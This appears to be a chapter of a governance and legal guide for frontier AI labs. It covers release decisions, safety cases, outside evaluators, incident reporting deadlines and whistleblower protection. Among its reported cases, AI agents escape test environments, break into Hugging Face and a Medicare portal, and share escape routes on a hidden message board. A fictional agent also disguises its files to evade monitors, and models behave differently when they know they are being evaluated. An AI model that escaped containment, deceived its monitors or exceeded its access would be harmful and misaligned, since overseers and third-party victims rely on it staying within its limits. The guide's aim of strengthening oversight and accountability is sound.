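In this invented example, Heron's lab plans to launch Heron 2 on Thursday, June 17, 2027. The model is over the lab's cyber threshold, so every control in Annex B of the framework has to be working before launch. One of those controls is the identity check for advanced cyber features, and no more than 2% of attempts to evade it may succeed.

On Monday, testers get past the check in 9 of 200 attempts, or 4.5%. The safety staff object to the launch. The product team has customers waiting and proposes launching on time and fixing the check afterwards, which it expects to do by June 28.

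The legal head finds that this would break the framework. The chief executive could use the framework's 14-day exception, and the fix might be ready in time. But it isn't clear whether the exception covers customers as well as staff, and a regulator could argue that it doesn't. Using the exception would also put the advanced cyber features online with a check that testers have just bypassed.

The product lead then suggests launching with the advanced cyber features switched off. The safety lead likes this idea because a broken control does no harm while the features it protects are off. But the launch would still violate the framework, which requires every control to work. Its drafters hadn't thought of this case, so they made no exception for features that are switched off.

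| Date | Who acts | What happens | What the lab records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 14 | Safety lead | Places a hold on the release | Test results and the reason for the hold |
| Monday, June 14 | Product lead | Proposes a launch on time, then one without the cyber features | Both proposals and the cost of delay |
| Tuesday, June 15 | Legal head | Advises that both proposals conflict with the framework | Written advice, with the facts it relies on and the unclear points |
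| Tuesday, June 15 | Chief executive | Declines to use the exception and refers the dispute to the board's safety committee | The referral and the reasons |
| Wednesday, June 16 | Board's safety committee | Hears all three directly, keeps the hold, and approves a narrow amendment on condition that new tests succeed | Minutes, votes and any dissent in the objector's own words |
| Thursday, June 17 | Testers | Try to reach the switched-off features 200 times and fail each time | The methods and full results |
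| Friday, June 18 | Safety lead, head of security and legal head | Lift the hold, confirm the other controls, and publish the amended framework | Signed confirmations, the old and new texts, and the published justification |
| Monday, June 21 | Product lead | Launches Heron 2 without the advanced cyber features | The exact version and settings released |

The amendment allows a release when a control has failed, provided that the lab has switched off the feature that control protects and tested that users can't reach it. Zero successes in 200 attempts suggests, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below about 1.5%, which is within the 2% limit.

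Changing a safety rule the day before a launch should make the directors suspicious, so the safety lead has to state in writing whether the new wording permits any risk that the old wording would have stopped. In this case, the safety lead thinks it doesn't. If the safety lead had thought it did, or if the testers had reached the features, the committee should have kept the old text and waited for the fix.

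The deployment system should enforce the hold by blocking Heron 2's release until both the safety lead and the head of security approve it electronically, so that an engineer who gets an urgent call from the chief executive can't launch it alone. If the chief executive ordered someone to bypass the system, the legal head would go straight to the board under the lab's escalation rule. Staff who refused the order would also need protection.

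Internal audit looks at the case in September. It might ask why nobody tested the identity check until three days before the launch, since an earlier test would probably have avoided the dispute.

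## Building the release file and having it checked

The directors had one day to decide on Heron 2 and couldn't rerun any tests. They relied on the release file, which is the evidence and reasoning a lab assembles for a release decision. The lab publishes part of it as a system card or model report, and should assume that an auditor, a regulator or a court may later read the rest.

### What goes into the file

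The EU code requires signatories to send the AI Office a model report with much of the same material. METR's sample framework describes the process that should produce it.

| Part of the file | Contents for Heron 2 | EU code's model report | METR's sample framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model description | Exact version, settings, tools and expected users | How the lab built the model, which versions it will offer, and how they should behave | What the model can do, what it tends to do, and what access it will have |
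| Evaluations and their limits | Scores, test conditions, and what nobody tested | Results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Strong elicitation, and tests that others can reproduce |
| Safeguards and their tests | Each control, who attacked it, and how often they succeeded | The safeguards and their limitations | How effective the safeguards are for the level of risk |
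| Residual risk | The estimate, the margin and the assumptions | Why the risk is acceptable, and when that reasoning would stop holding | Comparison with the risk tiers, with margins that reflect uncertainty |
| Dissent | Objections in the objectors' own words, with replies | No separate requirement | Outside assessments may inform the decision |
| Decision and conditions | Who decided, when, and on what conditions | How the lab decided, and whether outsiders contributed | Release only if the risk is acceptable; updates after material changes |

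Most of the legal head's checks need no technical training. The first is to compare the version number in each test report with the one in the deployment system. If engineers retrained Heron 2's filters on Wednesday, Monday's test results are for a version that won't be released.

For evaluations, the legal head should ask how far the true figure could be from the measured one. Suppose the product team repairs Heron 2's identity check and testers then get past it in 3 of 200 attempts. That is 1.5%, under the framework's limit of 2%, but with so few attempts the true rate could easily be 4%. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or the true one. The legal head should settle that before the lab relies on the result.

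How much a safeguard test reveals depends on the testers' skill, the time they have and their knowledge of the safeguards. Two specialists who have a month and know how the filters work will find more than ten contractors who spend an afternoon on them. For models over its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the August 2025 version of METR's framework requires the lab to verify that testers can't find a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards, in thousands of hours of attempts. A lawyer can't judge the quality of those attempts but can ask for timesheets showing how long the testers spent.

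The residual risk section should list the events that would invalidate its reasoning. For the first Heron, one such event was an outside team publishing software that raised the cyber score to 70%. The list helps only if someone watches for each event.

The legal head should leave the dissent section unedited, even where it's badly written, because editing tends to soften objections. The person who made the decision then writes a reply.

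According to Zacherl's edition, the EU code lets a lab refer to reports it has already sent to the AI Office, or cover several models in one report if it can't explain one without the others. Smaller companies may give less detail. Signatories keep old versions of their technical documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, so it would be simplest to keep the whole release file that long.

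A system card is too narrow to be the whole release file. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, for example, covers only that model, while the company's statement that it has met its threshold for automated research is in a prospectus. Someone deciding what Anthropic's policy requires needs both documents, so the internal file should include both.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains why the model is safe enough, which a release file can fail to do even when it contains every relevant document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

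Suppose Heron's lab wants to let Heron 2 work on the company's own code. One claim in the safety case might be that Heron 2 doesn't try to disable the monitoring while it works. Four pieces of evidence could support this, adapted from the claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, is assessing:

- Heron 2's training did not reward tampering with controls.
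- Testers tried hard to provoke tampering and failed.
- Monitors found no tampering in 40,000 earlier work sessions.
- The monitors would have noticed tampering if it had happened.

The last point is the weakest, and the third depends on it. The lab plants 100 fake tampering attempts in the logs, and the monitors catch 80. If they would catch real ones equally often, finding none in 40,000 sessions suggests, with 95% confidence, that there were no more than about four. But if Heron 2 hides its reasoning and the monitors catch only 5% of real attempts, there could have been 60. The lab knows how often its monitors catch fakes its own staff invented, but it has to guess how often they would catch real attempts.

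Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) indicates that this problem is real, citing joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. This finding also weakens the second piece of evidence. A written safety case doesn't remove these doubts, but it lets a director see that the claim depends mainly on the monitors and ask for a better test of them.

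Writing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe and had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. An AI lab that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake.

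#### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

The September 2026 proposal from OpenAI would apply this method to frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. 卜 describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers how the lab trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the case.

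The dissent report is probably the best idea here, because it makes disagreement someone's job. The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. METR's August 2025 framework, by contrast, requires both a third party and a governance board to approve the safety case for internal use of a model that can automate AI research. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. It raises the concern that an approach that relies on listing risks can miss some.

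OpenAI presented these as early guidelines it was still implementing, so they aren't evidence that every current run has a complete safety case. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

### Checking a public claim

Heron's press office drafts this sentence for the launch of Heron 2:

> Independent experts have confirmed that criminals can't use Heron 2 for cyberattacks.

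The legal head asks which test supports it. The answer is the test of June 17, in which testers tried 200 times to reach the advanced cyber features that the lab had switched off. The testers were the lab's own staff, so "independent" is false. They tested whether people could reach those features, and not whether a criminal could misuse the rest of the model, which still writes code. Even for the features, 200 failures don't show that access is impossible. The legal head changes the sentence to this:

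> In June 2027, our own testers tried 200 times to reach Heron 2's advanced cyber features, which are switched off at launch, and did not succeed.

The new sentence is duller, but the lab can prove it. It will go out of date when the features come back, so someone has to remove it from the website that day.

Small words often limit what a claim covers. In its November account, OpenAI claimed to monitor its frontier models in "most" of the settings where staff or customers use them, so a headline that left out "most" would be false.

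No test backs a promise yet, so the legal head should trace it to a contract or a budget. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on November 16. One of them, the nonprofit lab Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. If nobody had negotiated the terms in September, OpenAI could more safely have promised to give evaluators access to specified systems and publish the limits.

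### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client keep certain communications with a lawyer out of court and away from investigators. Copying the legal department on a document generally doesn't make it privileged, though engineers sometimes believe it does.

In the **United States**, privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this to employees who talk to their company's lawyers, but held that the underlying facts are not protected. If a tester emails the legal head to ask whether a 4.5% failure rate breaches the framework, the question may be privileged, but the failure rate isn't. The test report isn't privileged either, because the lab would have produced it without a lawyer. In 2022, the Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to add lawyers to sensitive emails so that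 it could withhold them. Google denied wrongdoing, but a lab that adds lawyers to emails for this reason risks a similar dispute.

A separate American rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its outside law firm commission a report from the security company Mandiant, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A lab would probably have to hand over its ordinary evaluations too, even if it routed them through a law firm.

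In EU competition investigations, advice from in-house lawyers isn't protected by legal privilege. The *Akzo Nobel* case (2010) was partly about two emails between a manager and a company lawyer that Commission officials had copied during a raid. The Court of Justice ruled that an employed lawyer isn't independent enough for privilege, even as a member of a national bar. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the lab shouldn't assume that it will treat in-house advice more generously there. For the most sensitive European questions, the lab should hire an outside lawyer qualified in the European Economic Area, because EU privilege doesn't cover an American firm's advice either.

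Licensed lawyers in China have a duty of confidentiality, with exceptions, but Chinese law has no general privilege that lets a company withhold documents from the authorities. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Hangzhou lab sued in California could therefore face an American order to produce its release file and a Chinese ban on sending it. Its legal head needs to decide where to store the file before any such lawsuit.

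These rules make it worth separating legal advice from the safety record. The release file contains the facts, the risk estimate and the decision, written for readers the lab may not like. The legal analysis goes in a separate memo, sent only to those who need it.

### Candid records and lawsuits

The fear of litigation is well founded. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, citing the company's own admissions about the dangers of AI. A lawyer who reads those filings might reasonably tell engineers to write less.

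This would be bad advice for a frontier lab. Logs and test results exist whether or not anyone comments on them, and a court can make the engineers testify. If the lab writes down only its reassuring conclusions, a plaintiff will compare them with the raw results. More seriously, the directors will make worse decisions. A director who never learns that four of ten untrained volunteers got administrator access to a hospital's systems may approve a release that leads to a lawsuit.

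Candour still carries a legal risk, because a jury may mistake an engineer's honest worry for proof that the company knew of a danger. The lab can reduce this risk by asking staff to write what they observed and how sure they are, and to leave legal conclusions such as "negligent" to the lawyers. It should also answer every objection before the release. The decision to release is fairly easy to defend if the lab considered and tested a warning and gave its reasons for rejecting it, but not if nobody answered the warning.

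The legal head must never ask anyone to delete or soften a result. Once the lab expects a lawsuit, destroying relevant documents can lead to penalties in an American court, and a jury may assume that the missing documents were damaging.

Legislators could make this tradeoff easier. In 2005, the United States made certain safety reports privileged so that hospitals and doctors could study their mistakes without handing the analysis to plaintiffs. Plaintiffs can still obtain ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI labs might improve their files, but it would have to be narrow, or labs would label everything embarrassing as protected.

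### Outside checks

| Check | What outsiders can see | Who pays | What they have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model, sometimes with its reasoning visible or its safeguards reduced | Public funds for government institutes; otherwise varies | Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that awareness of evaluation changes models' behaviour |
| Review of a lab's reports and compliance | Unredacted reports and supporting records | METR has traditionally taken no fee from labs | METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low but doubted its position on one threshold |
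| Embedded evaluators | Selected models, records and staff, on site | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Main reports still to come |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Should include the full framework and release files | Presumably the lab | Nothing yet; the duty begins in 2028 |

**Testing before release** is the easiest check to arrange because the lab can give outsiders an early version of the model and little else, so it reveals little about how the lab trained the model or what the model did during internal use. Under METR's framework, outside evaluators get the most capable version of the model, with visible reasoning and minimal safeguards, unless the lab has already assessed a model that is at least as risky. Testers who don't get such a version mostly learn how well the safeguards work.

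**Reviewing compliance** means checking whether the lab kept its own promises. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came fairly close, though it covered a risk assessment rather than the whole framework. A compliance reviewer would pick a release and ask for the record behind each clause of the framework. This work is less interesting than studying a model's intentions, and few organisations seem to do it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of OpenAI's four new assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

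#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the lab for weeks or months. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had only six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

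OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose terms differ considerably.

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls. It will publish two reports.
- **METR** is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed.
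- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can read the models' raw reasoning and some of the safety case documents.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the public has no other way to study those models. But the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo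 establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

These rights to describe the limits are very useful, because any lab will withhold some secrets and a reader who knows what an evaluator couldn't see can discount the conclusions accordingly. But they don't help with problems the evaluator never hears about. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

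Employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, including its technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had been developing its policies for that investigation as it went along. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. An outsider can't tell which account is right. Heron's legal head can avoid a similar dispute by writing a one-page rule before the evaluators arrive that lists what staff may share freely, what needs approval, and who gives that approval within a day.

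#### Audits required by law

Illinois's audits will differ from these arrangements because a large developer can't cancel them when the results are unfavorable. The lab will presumably still choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with financial audits, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The lab can reduce this pressure by having the board's audit committee hire the firm, fixing the fee in advance and changing auditors every few years.

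California's public registry of auditors can help a lab find a firm and show outsiders who is in the business, but an entry on it isn't evidence that anyone has audited a particular lab. Heron's legal head should still ask each candidate who on the team has run a cyber evaluation, because someone without that experience could confirm that the lab ran 200 tests on Heron 2 and miss that the attacks were weak.

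The first Illinois audit will probably begin with a request for old records. A trial audit of Heron 2's file in 2027 would show which records are missing while the people who ran the tests still remember what they did.

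## Responding to incidents and staff warnings

A serious incident is an event involving a model that a law or framework requires the lab to record, investigate or report. Unusually detailed records of two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, both caused mainly by unreleased models, show how long information can take to reach someone who will act on it.

### Who knew what about Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour since May. The table combines OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach, a commentator who summarised the company's timeline.

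| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Not reported |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in a cyber evaluation were using an internal server as a message board and a route into the network | Advised that the evaluation could continue |
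| July 5–7 | OpenAI's incident leaders | Agents had taken administrator control of that server | Took it offline, rebuilt it, told the software's developer about the flaw, and resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 13 | Hugging Face | Someone had broken in | Cut off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | The attacker was an AI agent system, but not whose | Published a disclosure that mentioned a report to law enforcement |
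| July 17 | OpenAI | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI's responders | A new alert led to stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its models were behind the attack | Told the public |

The people who responded on June 27 knew about the message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the new incident didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They saw a compromised server and repaired it. If they had also known what happened in May and June, they would have seen that agents had been sharing ways to escape their test environments for weeks.

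OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both versions depend on OpenAI's own account, which includes a timeline that doesn't show when the company's lawyers found out.

The delay also left the police with a complaint against an unknown attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, though the company's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

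### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

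OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, during a review of old evaluation and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, at least 29 days later. It emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

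The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, although a phone call from OpenAI would probably have shortened that part too. The four weeks before the email were worse, because OpenAI knew about a security flaw in a government system while the people who could fix it were unaware of it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had learnt it was better to inform people "even with partial information" and would now notify affected parties immediately.

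### From detection to publication

Before any incident, the legal head writes a list of events that staff must report to an on-call lawyer. The list should describe events in engineers' own words, such as "a model reached the internet without permission", because few engineers will recognise a "critical safety incident". OpenAI is developing similar triggers, graded by severity. Labs also depend on outsiders to detect incidents. In Zacherl's edition of the EU code, signatories promise to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users to report problems.

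Whoever has the authority to stop the model then contains the incident without waiting for legal advice, but needs that advice before touching anyone else's systems. For example, OpenAI's agents had stored files in an account with another company. A lab that used a leaked password to enter such an account and delete the files might be committing a second intrusion.

Containing an incident can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in early July, it cleared the agents' message board, though it had preserved the old server's storage. The legal head tells staff to copy before they delete, suspends the automatic deletion of chats and logs, and makes sure someone securely stores the exact version of the model involved. Signatories of the EU code keep incident records for at least five years.

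To classify the incident, the legal head compares the facts with each legal definition and writes down what is still unknown. The safest deadline to work to is the one for the most serious classification the facts plausibly support, because the lab can correct its report later but can't undo a missed deadline.

The lab should usually notify the victim first, since the victim may be the only one who can fix the vulnerability. Neither the EU code's incident measures nor SB 53 requires this, although a contract or another law might. The legal head should phone a named person, follow up in writing, and keep calling until somebody confirms they have understood.

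During the investigation, the legal head keeps the facts separate from the legal advice and decides what data outside firms may see. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI's outside lawyers, but the Capital One ruling suggests that hiring experts through lawyers won't always keep their reports out of court. A lab should also choose and test an open-weight model that it can run on its own servers before it needs one. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

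Next, the lab corrects the causes. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and its agents were back on the internet the next day. The legal head should therefore ask for an explanation of the model's behavior, as well as proof that the known flaws are fixed, before work resumes. Each correction needs an owner and a date, and some will require amending the framework. Under METR's template, the lab also uses incident data when it next identifies risks.

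Finally, the lab publishes an account that matches what it told the authorities. A victim may want to control the timing. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, for example, planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The lab can reasonably wait a few days while a victim fixes a flaw, but it should agree on an end date with the victim.

OpenAI's record on reporting incidents is mixed. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) says that on September 5 the company promised a framework for reporting such escapes. An Australian official soon quoted press reports of the framework's targets, which were six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and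 twelve for those needing a minor investigation. OpenAI presumably decides when an incident is ready, so the six-day target may be easy to meet.

### The legal deadlines

The American and European deadlines below concern dangerous models. The Chinese deadlines come from the general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法), in force since November 1, 2025.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
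|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Awareness that it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Awareness that it was involved in a death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Awareness that it was involved in serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
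| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | State authorities |
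| China, critical infrastructure | Discovery of an incident graded "relatively major" (较大) or worse | 1 hour | The sector's regulator and the police |
| China, most other network operators | Same | 4 hours | Provincial internet regulator |

The EU code also requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require the first report. In China, a summary is due within 30 days after the operator deals with the incident.

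The European figures come from Zacherl's edition of the code. The legal head should copy all the deadlines from the current official texts into the incident plan.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
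- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a lab would not have to report the theft of all its model weights if nobody was hurt. The EU code would require the lab to report it within five days.

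California's rule probably didn't cover either OpenAI case. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth definition might fit the Hugging Face attack, because the test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke an escape. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents' tricks were deception.

The EU code fits better. If it applied, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was due by July 25, five days after the company made the connection. The Medicare report would have been due no later than August 17, more than three weeks before the email to Services Australia. OpenAI could answer that a breach with a "low" impact, at an agency outside the EU, wasn't serious as the code defines the term.

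China's deadlines are the shortest, but they concern damage to networks, data and services. An incident counts as relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan. If Egret deceived its testers but caused no damage, its lab would not have to report it under these rules.

### Friday evening at Heron's lab

At 7 p.m. on Friday, October 8, 2027, an engineer in Toronto discovers that an agent got out of a test on Wednesday. The agent runs on Heron 3, a fictional, unreleased model. It entered the network of a Dutch electricity company, which had a 40-minute local power cut on Thursday. It also passed through a server at the lab's Shanghai subsidiary, which holds records on 1.3 million people. The agent had disguised its files as routine test output, and the monitors didn't flag them.

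Nobody knows yet whether the model caused the power cut or copied the records. The lab has signed the EU code, and the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of pre-training, so the lab can't assume that an unreleased model is exempt.

| Deadline, Toronto time | Rule | Applies if |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, October 8, 11 p.m. | China, 4 hours | The agent exposed the Shanghai records |
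| Saturday, October 9, 7 p.m. | California, 24 hours | This is a critical safety incident that puts lives at imminent risk |
| Sunday, October 10 | EU code, 2 days | The agent seriously and irreversibly disrupted the power supply |
| Monday, October 11, 7 p.m. | New York, 72 hours | This is a critical safety incident |
| Wednesday, October 13 | EU code, 5 days | This is a serious cybersecurity breach |
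| Saturday, October 23 | California, 15 days | This is a critical safety incident |

The first deadline depends on a fact that the lab probably can't establish by 11 p.m., so the legal head has the subsidiary file a short report at 10:30. It states that the agent reached the server and that the lab doesn't know whether the agent copied anything. The report doesn't claim that no data leaked, because if that turned out to be false, every later report would contradict it. All the reports draw on one fact sheet, which gives the time and source of each fact and lists the open questions.

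The legal head also phones the electricity company on Friday night. On Saturday morning, its engineers trace the power cut to a faulty transformer that the agent couldn't have reached, so the 24-hour and two-day deadlines no longer apply. The company asks the lab to say nothing publicly until Thursday. The legal head agrees but explains that the reports to the authorities can't wait.

That leaves California's fourth definition, which New York's law largely shares. The agent did deceive the monitors, and the test was not meant to provoke this. Whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion. The safety lead thinks it did, because the same trick would have hidden a more dangerous attack, while the head of research thinks the agent was just tidying up.

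The legal head reports to both states on Monday, a public holiday in Ontario and New York, and describes the disagreement. California lets a developer amend its report and exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so filing an unnecessary one does little harm. Failing to file a required one could cost up to $1 million. The legal head sends the European report on Tuesday, a day early.

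The clocks' start time is also uncertain. Suppose an engineer had seen the agent's traffic on Wednesday at 7 p.m. and ignored it, much as OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue on June 27. New York could argue that the lab knew enough that evening to start its 72 hours, which would then have ended on Saturday. The lab's best protection is to make sure that engineers report such traffic the same day they see it.

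### Protecting staff who give warnings

Staff often see a problem before the legal head does. An internal OpenAI team had noticed the message board in May, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack on the German wiki for weeks. The EU code's signs of a healthy risk culture include active internal reporting channels and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

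California has the most specific rules. Under SB 53, a frontier developer can't punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists. The developer also can't use a contract to prevent such a report. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

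If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also award the employee's legal fees.

The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who happens to find a bad test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

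Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, so the channel has to let the lab reply to someone whose name it doesn't know. They must also share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director the report accuses. The legal head represents the company, so reports should also go to someone else, such as the chair of the board's audit committee.

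**The EU** protects more people through its Whistleblower Directive, which has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and applies to contractors and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days, and give feedback within three months. Staff can go straight to an authority, and the AI Office has its own channel for anonymous reports. Staff can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The details depend on each country's law, and it isn't clear how far the directive protects an engineer who works in Toronto or Hangzhou.

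The EU code adds weaker safeguards. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include giving annual reminders of the whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities.

**China** has no general whistleblower law. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's details confidential. In 2019, the State Council called for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations, but this was guidance to government departments. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employee dismissed without legal grounds can seek reinstatement or double severance pay, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. These rules offer little protection to someone who reports a dangerous but lawful model, and people can be punished for disclosing trade or state secrets. Egret's legal head would need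 to write most of the protection into company policy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI's legal documents discouraged former staff from giving such warnings. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

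The restriction relied on two sets of documents. The equity terms required departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or lose their units. The release, which they saw when they left, also contained the ban on criticism. Companies often ask for a release but usually offer severance pay in return. OpenAI asked people to sign to keep pay they had already earned. Vox found that the company had given some departing employees only seven days to decide.

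Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, which he expected to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Few people can afford to do that, so the public had no way to tell whether other former employees were silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed.

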